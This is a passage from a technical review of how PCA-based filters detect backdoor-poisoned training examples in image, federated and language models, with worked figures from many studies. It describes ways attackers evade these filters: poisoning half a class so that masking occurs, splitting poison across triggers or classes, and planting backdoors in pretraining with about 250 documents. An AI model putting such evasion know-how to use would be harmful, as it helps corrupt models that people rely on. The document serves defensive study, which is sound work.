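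Masking also affects methods that don't use PCA. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) tested scores that compare each example with its nearest neighbours, using models that learn to match images with captions. One of these scores, local intrinsic dimensionality, tended to be high for poisoned examples at low poisoning rates. At a rate of 10%, its AUROC was 0.0, so practically every poisoned example ranked below every clean one. The poisoned examples had become each other's neighbours. Other neighbour-based scores still worked at 10% when they used more neighbours.

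### Why classical PCA turns towards a group of outliers

As shown earlier, a gap of Δ between two groups adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between them. This amount grows with ε until the groups are equal in size. *ROBPCA* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden, 2005) showed the effect on real data by comparing classical PCA with the robust version it introduced.

One dataset contained infrared measurements of 39 petrol samples, six of which contained added alcohol. Classical PCA with two components flagged only one of the six, and only just. Yet the variance along its first component was 0.13, compared with a robust estimate of 0.01, which implies that the alcohol samples were roughly ten standard deviations from the rest.

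Another dataset contained X-ray spectra of 180 pieces of glass. Someone had cleaned the detector's window before the last 38 measurements, which made the readings higher. Classical PCA found no important outliers. The robust method flagged 37 of the 38 as a separate group and placed the remaining one between that group and the rest. It also picked out ten samples with unusually high calcium.

Classical PCA found the outliers in a dataset of 111 cars. The five most extreme had the impossible value of −2 for rear headroom, luggage space and two other measurements.

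Group size helps explain these results. The table compares the standard cut-off with the highest average squared score distance each group could reach if its members were identical on the first component and ordinary on the others. These averages are calculated, not taken from the paper.

| Dataset | Outliers in the group | Components | Highest average squared distance | Squared cut-off | Flagged by classical PCA |
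|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 6 of 39 (15%) | 2 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 1 |
| Glass | 38 of 180 (21%) | 3 | 5.7 | 9.3 | None of importance |
| Cars | 5 of 111 (5%) | 2 | 22 | 7.4 | All 5 |

Even with the five cars, which it did find, classical PCA misclassified the type of outlier. The robust fit classed them as bad leverage points, meaning they lie far from the centre and off the retained components. Classical PCA had tilted its components towards the cars, which shrank their orthogonal distances and made them "good" leverage points that appear to follow the pattern of the other observations.

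Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust principal component analysis for accurate outlier sample detection in RNA-Seq data*, found something similar in measurements of gene activity from 12 mouse samples. Two robust methods, one of them ROBPCA, flagged the same two samples, while classical PCA flagged none. But ROBPCA also wrongly flagged a sample in three of four simulated datasets that had no outliers, while the other robust method flagged none.

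### How ROBPCA resists a large group

ROBPCA combines two techniques. Projection pursuit searches for informative directions and can handle thousands of variables. Robust covariance estimation is more accurate but needs more observations than variables. The method uses projection pursuit to reduce the number of dimensions, then estimates the covariance in the smaller space:

1. Use SVD to express the data in as few dimensions as possible without losing information.
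2. Draw lines through pairs of observations, up to 250 of them, and project all the data onto each line. Measure how far each observation lies from a robust centre, relative to a robust spread, and record its largest value over all the lines.
3. Keep the observations with the smallest values, 75% of them by default, and use their covariance to choose a small number of components.
4. Project all the data onto these components and search for the subset, of the same size as before, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. This is roughly the most tightly packed subset.
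5. Use that subset to estimate the final centre, components and variances.

The method works only if the observations left out in step 3 outnumber the outliers, so the default setting tolerates just under 25% outliers. An analyst can keep fewer observations, but no fewer than half.

Hubert and colleagues also simulated data in which 10% or 20% of the observations were outliers. In every case, at least one classical component was almost at right angles to all the true directions. ROBPCA always came closest to those directions, and did poorly only when the data had heavy tails and the outliers were fairly close to the regular observations.

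Computing PCA leverage from robust components isn't enough to fix it. If those components describe only real birds, the altered planes may differ from the birds in directions outside the components, which leverage doesn't measure. This happened with the petrol data, where the six alcohol samples had very large orthogonal distances from the robust components, even when the analysts kept seven components. A filter based on ROBPCA would therefore need to use orthogonal distance as well as leverage. Hayase and colleagues tried robust PCA in the first step of SPECTRE and saw no improvement. One possible reason is that SPECTRE works only if the retained components include the poisoned direction, and robust PCA tends to exclude it.

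### From 500 poisoned images to half the class

The example with 500 altered planes among 5,500 images labelled "bird" is a mild case of masking. With ten components, the earlier formula gives the planes an average leverage of at most 1.9 times the class mean, or about twice the average for real birds, which is well below a threshold of four times the mean. With one component, their average leverage could be up to a hundred times that of the birds, so the same images would stand out clearly.

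The next table applies the formula to larger groups added to 5,000 clean images. All leverages are multiples of the class mean.

| Poisoned images | Poisoned share (ε) | Poisoned leverage, one component | Clean leverage, one component | Poisoned leverage, ten components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9% | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,250 | 20% | 4 | 0.25 | 1.3 |
| 2,500 | 33% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 4,000 | 44% | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.03 |
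| 5,000 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6,000 | 55% | 0.83 | 1.2 | 0.98 |

When half the images are poisoned, the two groups have equal squared scores, which probably explains why the spectral-signature score failed in Tamang's heaviest attack on CIFAR-10. When more than half are poisoned, clean images have higher leverage, so the filter removes them first. The first component still separates the groups perfectly in this idealised case, because they lie on opposite sides of the average. A plot of the unsquared scores would show two distinct clusters, but not which one was poisoned.

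Multi-component leverage can find poisoned examples in real attacks more easily than these limits suggest. The closest available test is SPECTRE with ordinary whitening, which Hayase and colleagues tried on 500 poisoned images. Against a one-pixel trigger, it removed 471 of them, the same number as the first-component score. Against faint stripes, it removed 421, while the first-component score removed only 19. These attacks probably shift the poisoned images on several components, whereas the formula allows for a shift on only one.

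Poisoning half of a CIFAR-10 class requires adding 5,000 images, or 9% of the enlarged training set. In a dataset with 1,000 equally large classes, the added images would make up only about 0.1% of the enlarged training set. The share of poisoned examples within the class is therefore a better guide to masking than the overall poisoning rate.

### Methods that assume the poisoned group is smaller

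*Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2023) compares how several detectors perform when poisoned images become the majority. One of them, activation clustering, splits each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Another, SCAn, uses clean data to estimate how examples normally vary within a class, then tests whether a class contains two groups. If it does, SCAn also treats the smaller group as poisoned.

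CCA-UD, the detector that Guo and colleagues propose, checks clusters for a trigger without relying on their size. It subtracts the average representation of trusted images in a class from the average representation of a suspect cluster in that class. It then adds the difference to the representations of trusted images from other classes. If the network now assigns most of these images to that class, the difference probably contains the trigger, and the detector flags the whole cluster.

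The table shows the AUROC of each method on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger and false labels.

| Poisoned share of class | Activation clustering | SCAn | CCA-UD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.563 | 0.810 | 0.949 |
| 9.6% | 0.757 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 26% | 0.997 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 36% | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 55% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.000 |

At a poisoned share of 55%, activation clustering and SCAn still separated clean and poisoned images almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed. At its chosen threshold, SCAn flagged every clean image in the class and only 0.2% of the poisoned ones. On traffic signs, this reversal didn't occur at the same poisoned share, and activation clustering still had an AUROC of 0.87 and SCAn 0.89.

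Thresholds can fail at even lower poisoning rates. When 36% of a class was poisoned, activation clustering ranked the digits almost perfectly but flagged none of the poisoned ones. Guo and colleagues had set its threshold using clean data, and a cluster containing 36% of the class was too large to flag under that threshold.

At 55% poisoning, CCA-UD caught all the poisoned digits and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Its advantage comes partly from the trusted images, which give it a baseline that the attacker can't shift. The spectral-signature score and PCA leverage have no such baseline.

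*BackdoorBench* (2024), a broad comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, also suggests that defences that depend on filtering miss more poisoned examples as the poisoning rate rises, so the attack succeeds more often. Fine-tuning the finished model on clean data can work better at high rates. The paper suggests this may be because a heavily poisoned model fits the clean data less well, so further training on it changes the model's weights more.

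### Several triggers in one class

If the poisoned images contain different triggers, the network may shift them in different directions. Each direction then gets only part of the variance that a single trigger would have produced. Suppose the 500 altered planes were split evenly between two triggers, which shifted the representations equally far but at right angles. The largest singular value the planes could produce by themselves would fall from about 1,450 with one trigger to 1,080, below the birds' two largest, 1,194 and 1,116. With three triggers, it would fall to about 880, below the birds' third-largest, 968. Real triggers would probably shift the representations in more similar directions, since all the images still show planes.

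Hayase and colleagues tested this by dividing their 500 altered truck images among several pixel triggers. The first-component filter removed 471 of them when there was one trigger, 172 when there were two, and 147 when there were three. After the network was retrained on the remaining data, images with a single trigger fooled it 0.4% of the time in the one-trigger attack and about two-thirds of the time in the other two.

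The result was similar for nine other pairs of classes. With three triggers, the filter removed at most 17 of the 500 poisoned images for seven pairs, and 93 and 159 for the other two. With one trigger, it removed at least 195 for every pair. Dividing the poison among three triggers therefore makes the first-component score less effective than might be expected, given that the attack still uses 500 images in one class.

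PCA leverage should be less affected, because it counts every retained component equally. The fixed total can even help the defender. With three separate triggers, each group of about 167 images has a component largely to itself, so that component's leverage is divided among about 167 poisoned images instead of 500. If the three directions are among ten retained components, the poisoned images' highest possible average leverage rises from 1.9 to 3.9 times the mean, under the same assumptions as before. The table shows how many poisoned images each method removed.

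| Trigger | Poisoned images | First component only | Ordinary whitening | Robust whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Three different pixels | 500 | 147 | 336 | 490 |
| Three different pixels | 250 | 0 | 119 | 245 |
| Three different pixels | 125 | 0 | 37 | 123 |
| One stripe pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two stripe patterns | 500 | 176 | 407 | 493 |
| Two stripe patterns | 250 | 10 | 115 | 248 |
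| Two stripe patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |

Ordinary whitening did much better than the first component against several triggers, as expected from the calculation. But it caught fewer poisoned images when the poisoning used three pixel triggers instead of one, so the benefit of smaller groups didn't make up for the weaker signal. One likely reason is that the network amplifies a trigger less when fewer training examples contain it. The retained components may also have left out some of the triggers' directions.

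The stripes are an exception, because the first component found more images with two patterns than with one. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so this may be chance.

Robust whitening was the most reliable method, but its results varied. For the nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed between 300 and 498 of the 500 images with three triggers. When the poisoned images were planes labelled "truck", it left 126 of them, and images with one trigger still fooled the retrained network 22% of the time.

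Guo and colleagues suggest that CCA-UD could also handle several triggers, since each would form its own cluster, which the detector would test separately. They infer this from the method's design rather than from a measurement. Their settings require about 20 nearby examples to form a cluster, but the detector also flags any example that belongs to no cluster, so a very small group wouldn't automatically escape detection.

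### Triggers that differ from image to image

Some attacks give every poisoned image a slightly different trigger. The network may still learn one internal feature that responds to all of them, so the representations don't necessarily scatter. Guo and colleagues expect these images to share one or more features but vary more than images with a fixed trigger.

The spectral-signature score's results against these attacks have varied widely. *RPP* (2026) reports that the score caught 93% of images poisoned with a fixed patch, but only 46% of those poisoned by ISSBA and 60% of those poisoned by WaNet. In their comparison on ResNet18, Qi and colleagues found much higher rates of 95% for ISSBA and 87% for WaNet.

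Much of the difference probably comes from how many images each filter removed. The filter in *RPP* discarded 4% of the clean images in the ISSBA test and 9% in the WaNet test. The filter used by Qi and colleagues discarded 29% and 48%, because they had poisoned more images and so set a higher limit. On traffic signs, their filter caught 54% of the WaNet images but discarded 50% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than removing images at random.

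SPECTRE caught 93% of the ISSBA images and all of the Dynamic images on CIFAR-10. It caught 89% of the WaNet images on CIFAR-10 but none on traffic signs in any of the three runs, which suggests that it had filtered the wrong class there.

### Several target classes

An attacker can also divide the poison among classes, which lowers ε in each of them. In CIFAR-10, 500 poisoned images make up 9% of a class if they all target it, but only 1% of each class if they are spread evenly over all ten. By the earlier estimate, 50 altered plane images are too few to align even the third component with the poisoned direction, so the first-component filter would probably miss nearly all of them. As with any small group, PCA leverage could do better only if the defender kept enough components to include that direction.

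Spreading the poison across classes also defeats methods that first identify the attacked class. SPECTRE, for example, filters only one class. If all ten classes contained 50 poisoned images each, it would leave 450 of the 500 in the training set even if it removed every poisoned image from the class it selected. The size of the raw spectral-signature score would also be a poor guide to which class to filter, since poisoning could raise it in every class.

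Comparing classes is difficult even with only one target class. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which studies detectors for trained models, points out that classes with strong or distinctive features can produce unusually high detection scores without a backdoor. In a backdoored model, such a class can score as high as the real target.

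*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) tested models in which all ten CIFAR-10 classes were targets. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time on average, and the models still classified 93% of ordinary images correctly. According to the paper, this setting harms SODA, a detector that looks for one class that differs from the others. The paper's own method, which judges whole models, perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. More backdoors can therefore make a compromised model easier to detect, while making it harder to identify the class or training examples responsible.

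*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) argues that defences designed for one fixed trigger fail when an attacker spreads several triggers over different classes. Newer filters may not have solved this problem. *SCR* doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate, but it was designed for attacks with a single target class, and the paper leaves more general attacks to future work.

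A defender can still filter every class separately, as Tran and colleagues do, and could use robust whitening instead of the first component. The number of clean images lost depends on the limit set for each class, because the filter removes 1.5 times that many images from the class. With 50 poisoned images in each of ten classes, a limit of 50 would remove 750 images in total, at least 250 of them clean. A defender who expected one heavily poisoned class and set the limit at 500 would remove ten times as many.

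## What happens when the representation changes during training?

Every training step changes the network's representations, so a poisoned image can have high leverage at one point in training and ordinary leverage at another. Most filters use only the finished network. A defender can also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training and score the examples at each one. If the model keeps training on new data, there is no finished network, so the defender has to choose when to filter.

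### New components or old ones?

At a new checkpoint, the defender can recompute every representation, centre the results and find new principal components. The defender can also keep the components from an earlier checkpoint and project the new representations onto them, which takes less computation.

Components computed earlier in training can fail even if training only rotates the representations. In the example of five birds and a plane, suppose training rotates all six points by 90 degrees, which moves the plane from (4, 4) to (−4, 4). Recomputed components rotate by the same angle, so every score stays the same. On the old first component, however, the plane's squared score drops from 32 to 0, and birds A and B now have the highest scores. Components from one network are also useless for another that started from different random weights, because the two networks will probably store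 features in different activations even if they learn the same ones.

Some scores can withstand more than a rotation if the defender finds new components. Suppose training multiplies the centred data M by an invertible matrix A, which can stretch some directions more than others. Full-rank leverage, which uses every component, is then the diagonal of

MA(AᵀMᵀMA)⁻¹AᵀMᵀ = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

A cancels, so no example's leverage over all components changes. Leverage on the first Q components can change, because stretching can change which components come first. If training tripled every image's score on the second component in the bird example, the sum of squared scores on that component would rise from 5 to 45, exceeding the first component's 39. The plane's one-component leverage would fall from 0.82 to 0, while its leverage over both components would still be 0.82.

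| Change to the representations | First-component ranking | Leverage on Q components | Full-rank leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Same | Same | Same |
| Scaling everything equally | Same | Same | Same |
| Stretching some directions more than others | Can change | Can change | Same |
| Moving some examples and not others | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Full-rank leverage is the most stable of the three, but as shown earlier, it hardly distinguishes between examples when representations have thousands of entries. It also changes when the network learns a trigger, which moves the poisoned examples relative to the clean ones. A defender wants the score to respond to this movement.

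### How far the first component can swing

Even new components can give very different scores at neighbouring checkpoints. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how different they can be. It applies here to MMᵀ, the table of dot products between every pair of centred representations, which rotation doesn't affect. If training changes this table by E, a common form of the theorem is

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖/(s₁² − s₂²)

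where ‖E‖ is the size of the change (the largest absolute eigenvalue of E) and s₁ and s₂ are the first two singular values before it. The angle θ compares the old list of first-component scores with the new one. Because the data are centred, cos θ is the correlation between the two lists, ignoring its sign, so an angle of 90 degrees means that the old and new scores are uncorrelated.

For the clean birds, s₁ was 1,194 and s₂ was 1,116. Their squares differ by only 12.6% of s₁², so the theorem guarantees nothing once ‖E‖ reaches 6.3% of s₁². In the worst case, s₁ would fall by just over 3%, s₂ would rise by just under 4%, and they would meet at about 1,156. If they moved any further, the two components would swap, and the new scores would be uncorrelated with the old ones.

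With 500 altered planes in the class, the top two singular values were 1,613 and 1,207. The first would have to fall by about 12% and the second rise by about 18% for them to meet, so a large poisoned group makes the first component more stable as well as easier to find. The ranking is probably least stable when the poisoned group is barely large enough to compete for the first component. A small change in training could then determine whether the filter catches nearly all the poisoned images or almost none.

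Keeping several components helps because leverage adds up the shares on all of them, so it doesn't change if two retained components swap places or mix. A swap affects leverage only when it is between a retained and a discarded component, which is another reason not to keep exactly two components in the altered-planes example.

Wang and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to prove that robust whitening works. A distant poisoned group creates a clear gap between the first eigenvalue of the whitened data and the rest.

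### Before the network learns the trigger

At the start of training, the weights are random and the trigger has little effect on the representation. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a very small model that can detect a pattern along one direction in its input. If that direction is random and fixed, its squared overlap with the trigger averages 1/d of the maximum, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the direction is trained, it turns towards the trigger and reaches 60% to 95% of the maximum overlap.

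This makes attacks easier. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong in the model with a fixed direction, but only about three times as strong if the direction can adapt. Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and two simpler image collections. Weaker triggers were enough to attack the networks that learned features, at every share of poisoned examples. The same adaptation should make the poisoned examples detectable by a filter, so a checkpoint from before it happens is unlikely to reveal the trigger.

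An early checkpoint might still reveal false labels. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), poisoned images formed a separate cluster when the network was trained with labels, but lay close to other images of their true class when it was trained without them. If a network learns to distinguish planes from birds before it learns the trigger, planes with the trigger that are labelled "bird" may stand out for a time among the other images with that label, because they look like planes. This is an inference, and an early checkpoint wouldn't help against attacks that use correct labels.

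### How early networks learn backdoors

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) measured the training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, separately for clean and poisoned images. The researchers poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks. The loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in every case, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two passes through the training set.

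Removing the images with the lowest loss would not be enough, because some poisoned images have a high loss even though their average is lower. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too. Li and colleagues therefore increase the difference in loss between poisoned and clean images. Whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, their method raises it again, and only images that the network learns very quickly stay below that level. The method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and then trains the network to unlearn them.

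A network doesn't always learn the backdoor before the main task. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten characters on data from many participants. When 25% of the participants were malicious, the network learned the backdoor faster than the main task. When 3% were malicious, the attack still succeeded at most 1% of the time when the network reached 99% accuracy on the main task. The experiment by Li and colleagues was closer to the 25% case. When poisoned examples are falsely labeled as the target class, poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 makes them about half of that class, and at that share PCA leverage fails at any epoch because of masking.

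How quickly a network learns a backdoor also depends on how the attacker labels the poisoned images. In *FLARE*, Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) tracked two triggers over the first ten epochs. When all the poisoned images had the same target label, the attack success rate quickly approached 100%. When the label depended on the image's true class, the network learned the backdoor more slowly than the main task. When the labels were random and wrong, the attack success rate stayed near zero.

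Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, found that models learn a backdoor more readily when there are more poisoned examples, the trigger is larger, or the model can fit a more complex function. They measured this by gradually increasing the weight of the poisoned examples in training, rather than by tracking learning over epochs. They also found settings in which a strongly constrained model classified clean images well but did not learn the backdoor. Such a model would be safer to use, but its representations would probably be less useful for filtering out poisoned examples.

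A network can also learn a backdoor suddenly. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) reports that in ordinary training, the attack success rate rose gradually, with jumps at each drop in the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. When only some of the training images had labels, the success rate stayed low for many steps and then rose sharply. A defender who always filtered at the same epoch could therefore filter just before the poisoned examples became detectable.

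### Late training and collapse

When a classifier reaches almost zero training error, the last-layer representations of each class tend to bunch tightly around the class average, an effect called neural collapse. The altered planes have the label "bird", so collapse should pull their representations towards the bird average.

Granziol (2026) looked for this in CIFAR-10 networks trained with 1% poisoned data, in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*. In plots of the first two principal components, the trigger moved images from every other class into a compact region near the target class. The poisoned images were also less spread out than clean classes. But the components were computed from several classes, so they mainly describe differences between classes. Poisoned images that lie near the target class in these plots could still form a distinct group within it. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse*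 (2024) reports that poisoned training disrupts the symmetry of neural collapse, so the pull may be weaker in a backdoored network than in a clean one.

If the gap between the poisoned and clean groups shrinks by the same factor as the spread within them, the rankings stay the same. The filter fails only if the gap shrinks faster. We can estimate the margin before that happens for the 500 altered planes from the published singular values. The gap by itself would produce a singular value of about 1,453, compared with 1,194 for the clean birds' first component, so the two would be equal if the gap shrank by 18% relative to the birds' spread. Allowing for as much variation along the gap as the published figures permit raises the margin to about 34%. With only 250 planes, there may be no margin.

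Nobody appears to have measured whether the gap or the spread shrinks faster within a poisoned class. The original experiments on spectral signatures show only that enough of the gap often remains at the end of training to detect the poisoned examples.

### Layers and random seeds

Hou and colleagues found that the depth at which poisoned and clean images separated depended on the attack, and that no single layer worked for all attacks. Their method, FLARE, takes an unusually high or low activation from each channel in every hidden layer, combines these values into one representation, and splits the whole dataset into two clusters. It treats the denser, more stable cluster as poisoned.

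Using every layer doesn't guarantee better results. *SCR* tested FLARE, which uses every layer, against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10. FLARE caught at least 88% of the poisoned images in five of the attacks and at most 7% in the other seven. SPECTRE, which uses one layer, caught 86% on average, with a range of 38% to 100%, but it had an advantage because *SCR* gave it the target class and the number of poisoned images.

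Combining layers into one representation would create another problem for PCA leverage, because layers differ in scale and the one with the largest activations could supply most of the leading components. Computing leverage separately for each layer and averaging the results would avoid this, since total leverage is Q in every layer. But if the poison were detectable in only one layer, averaging would weaken its signal.

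Chance also affects whether the groups separate. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used rotation as the trigger, for example by rotating pictures of faces by 90 degrees and labeling them with another person's name. They trained several networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and other random choices in training. The poisoned images separated clearly from the clean ones in only some of these networks.

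In the face experiment, about ten of the 10,000 training images were poisoned. The spectral-signature filter found none of them in three runs out of five. Its average catch rate was 40%, so it must have caught all of them in the other two. One would expect this all-or-nothing pattern if the poisoned direction and an ordinary one had similar variance, so that either could rank first in a given run, but Wu and colleagues did not test that explanation.

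A defender could train several networks and combine their results. If each run had an independent 40% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 92% of the time. But the defender wouldn't know which runs had succeeded, and removing every image flagged by any of the five could discard up to five times as many clean images. Averaging each image's rank over the networks would discard fewer clean images, but the failed runs would weaken the evidence from the successful ones.

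### When training never ends

Federated learning is a setting where a filter has to work repeatedly. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the participants, who train it on their own data and send back updates. The data also change over time as participants and their habits change.

Wang and colleagues call the resulting problem backdoor leakage. A filter may remove most malicious updates in a round, but it rarely removes all of them, and the effects of the rest build up. A filter that removed 98% of malicious updates would let through as many in 1,200 rounds as would get through in 24 rounds without a filter. In a test with 3% malicious participants and 12,000 rounds, every existing defence that Wang and colleagues tried eventually failed, and the attack success rate approached 100%.

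The paper's solution, shadow learning, uses two models. The backbone model trains continuously on all the updates, including the malicious ones, so it learns the backdoor. The system accepts the backbone model's prediction unless it is the attacker's target class, in which case the system uses the prediction of the second model, called the shadow model.

The shadow model starts from random weights and trains only on updates that pass a filter. Training stops when the model's accuracy on the target class levels off. Filtering lowers the share of malicious updates. When that share is low, a network learns the main task before the backdoor, so stopping early leaves the backdoor mostly unlearned.

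Each participant sends the server the average backbone representation of its examples in the target class. Once the backbone's accuracy on that class has stabilised, the server builds the filter from principal components, a robust mean and covariance, and a cut-off, then reuses these values in later rounds. Reusing the components is reasonable because the backbone's representation should no longer be changing much. If accuracy on the target class later shifts by more than a set amount, the server starts a new shadow model, waits for the backbone to settle, and computes a new filter.

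The table shows attack success rates after continuous training. The third column is for SPECTRE applied to the representations in every round.

| Dataset | Malicious participants | Filtering every round | Shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 15% | 99.0% | 0.7% |
| Handwritten characters | 45% | 100% | 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45% | 90.9% | 18.7% |

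Wang and colleagues then changed the data every 400 rounds, at one point cutting the number of examples in four classes by 90%. With 15% of participants malicious, shadow learning was still 99.7% accurate, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. A version that retrained one model from scratch every 400 rounds and filtered in every round did much worse. Using the shadow model for every prediction worked better than that version. The researchers attribute this improvement to filtering only after the backbone had stabilized. It still did worse than the full method because the shadow model was trained on too few examples of the four reduced classes.

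The filter needs an upper limit on the malicious share and works best if the defender knows the target class. It also depends on what the participants send. When their data differed naturally, as with handwriting from different people, and each sent one average over all classes, the attack succeeded 57% to 74% of the time because honest differences between participants hid the malicious ones. When they sent averages for the target class alone, the attack succeeded 3% to 11% of the time.

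### Methods that follow training

Several recent methods look for evidence of poisoning in how training progresses. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) records every example's loss after each epoch and looks for unusual trajectories. Another method, Telltale, clusters the loss trajectories and, according to Hou and colleagues, mainly addresses attacks that use a single target label or leave labels correct. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists several successors to Anti-Backdoor Learning, including one that divides the data into clean and poisoned pools during training and another that gradually isolates fewer clean examples by mistake.

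Tracking individual examples during training can still miss small groups of poisoned ones. PoisonSpot (2025) tracks how each example influences sensitive parameters. *Checkerboard* (2026), which introduces an attack that uses correctly labeled images, tested PoisonSpot on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images. The clean images' scores varied so much that PoisonSpot missed most of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged many clean ones.

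Other methods examine the model's weights. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an auditor repeat each training step for the last layer or layers of a language model and compare the new weights with those the developer reported. A large difference suggests that the developer used undeclared data. But if someone else had poisoned the declared data, the weights would match and the check would miss the poisoning. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) compares changes between language-model checkpoints with known examples of harmful training. Its AUROC for backdoors was 0.23, worse than chance, but rose to 0.72 when the researchers added reference examples of backdoored training. The method flags whole checkpoints, so it can't identify the poisoned examples.

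### How to test leverage over checkpoints

None of these methods computes PCA leverage at successive checkpoints. The experiment would be fairly simple:

1. Poison one CIFAR-10 class with 50, 125 or 500 images, using one attack with false labels and one with correct labels. Train at least ten networks with different seeds for each combination, plus ten on clean data.
2. Save checkpoints after epochs 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, before and after each drop in the learning rate, and long after the training error reaches zero.
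3. At each checkpoint, compute the representations of the unmodified training files at three layers, without random flips or crops.
4. Find new components for each class and compute leverage with 1, 5, 10 and 50 of them, along with the spectral-signature score. Repeat the scoring with components from an earlier checkpoint.
5. Remove a fixed number of images by each score, and record the catch rate, the clean loss and the attack success rate at that checkpoint.

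The experimenters should also record the distance between the group averages, the spread within each group, and the correlation between scores at neighbouring checkpoints. These measurements would show whether a failure happened because the network hadn't learned the trigger, the gap between the groups had collapsed, or two principal components had swapped places.

The defender can average an image's leverage across checkpoints without rescaling, because the average leverage in a class is always Q/n. Raw spectral-signature scores grow and shrink with the representations, so checkpoints with large activations would dominate their average. But averaging leverage could dilute a signal that appears only briefly, so the experiment should compare the average with each image's highest leverage at any checkpoint.

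The experimenters would need to use one set of attacks and seeds to choose the layer, the number of components and how to combine checkpoints, then report results on another set. Otherwise they could pick the best epoch for each attack in hindsight, which a defender can't do.

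## Do these scores work on language and code models?

Nobody appears to have tested multi-component PCA leverage on the training data of a language or code model. Other filters based on principal components have caught more than 90% of the poisoned examples in some code models, but the results depend heavily on the model, the representation and the attack. These filters did little better than chance in a test where the attacker swapped secure code for insecure code and used no trigger. In pretraining, an attack can succeed with so little poisoned data, relative to the whole dataset, that the leading components are very unlikely to reveal it.

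### How text differs from images

Class labels let the defender of an image classifier filter each class separately, which raised the share of altered planes from 1% to 9.1%. A model that writes text or code has no such classes, so the defender usually analyses the whole training set at once and the share stays low. However, this discards fewer clean examples, because the defender removes 1.5 times the expected amount of poison once instead of once per class. If 1% of the data is poisoned and the ranking is perfect, the filter discards about 0.5% of the clean examples, compared with about 14% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

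A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a representation for each one. PCA needs one row per example, so the defender has to combine these representations. Averaging them can dilute the trigger's effect. If the trigger shifts 5 of 200 tokens, the average moves a fortieth as far. Scoring every token and keeping the highest score avoids this, but gives long texts more chances of a high score than short ones.

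A few directions can also dominate the variance. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *GradSentry* that the hidden representations of language models are highly anisotropic, meaning concentrated in some directions. Centring removes what all the examples share, but the remaining variation can still be very uneven.

This matters for the choice of score. Suppose one activation has a standard deviation of 100 across the clean examples, and all the others have a standard deviation of 1. Poisoned examples make up 1% of the data and lie 20 units from the clean ones in some other direction. The first principal component lies along the high-variance activation, and the second lies along the direction that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones.

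| Score over both components | Average clean example | Average poisoned example |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared projections | 10,001 | 10,393 |
| PCA leverage, multiplied by n | 1.2 | 80 |

The sum of squared projections is useless here because ordinary variation in the large activation gives it a standard deviation of about 14,000. PCA leverage corrects for that variation by dividing each squared projection by its component's variance, and it separates poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. But it works only if the defender keeps the component along which the poisoned examples differ. With 20 large activations instead of one, a defender who kept ten components would miss the poison.

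Rescaling every column before the decomposition, as Mejia and colleagues do with brain scans, would also fix the problem in this example. But it wouldn't help if the dominant direction were spread over hundreds of activations and none of them were unusually large.

### A few hundred documents among millions

The poisoned share can be far smaller in pretraining than in any of the image experiments. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest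 models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The next table lists their share of the training data alongside two distances calculated from the earlier formulas. As before, σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share (ε) | Distance that guarantees separation | Distance at which the poison takes over the first component |
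|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 414σ | 169σ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,900σ | 790σ |

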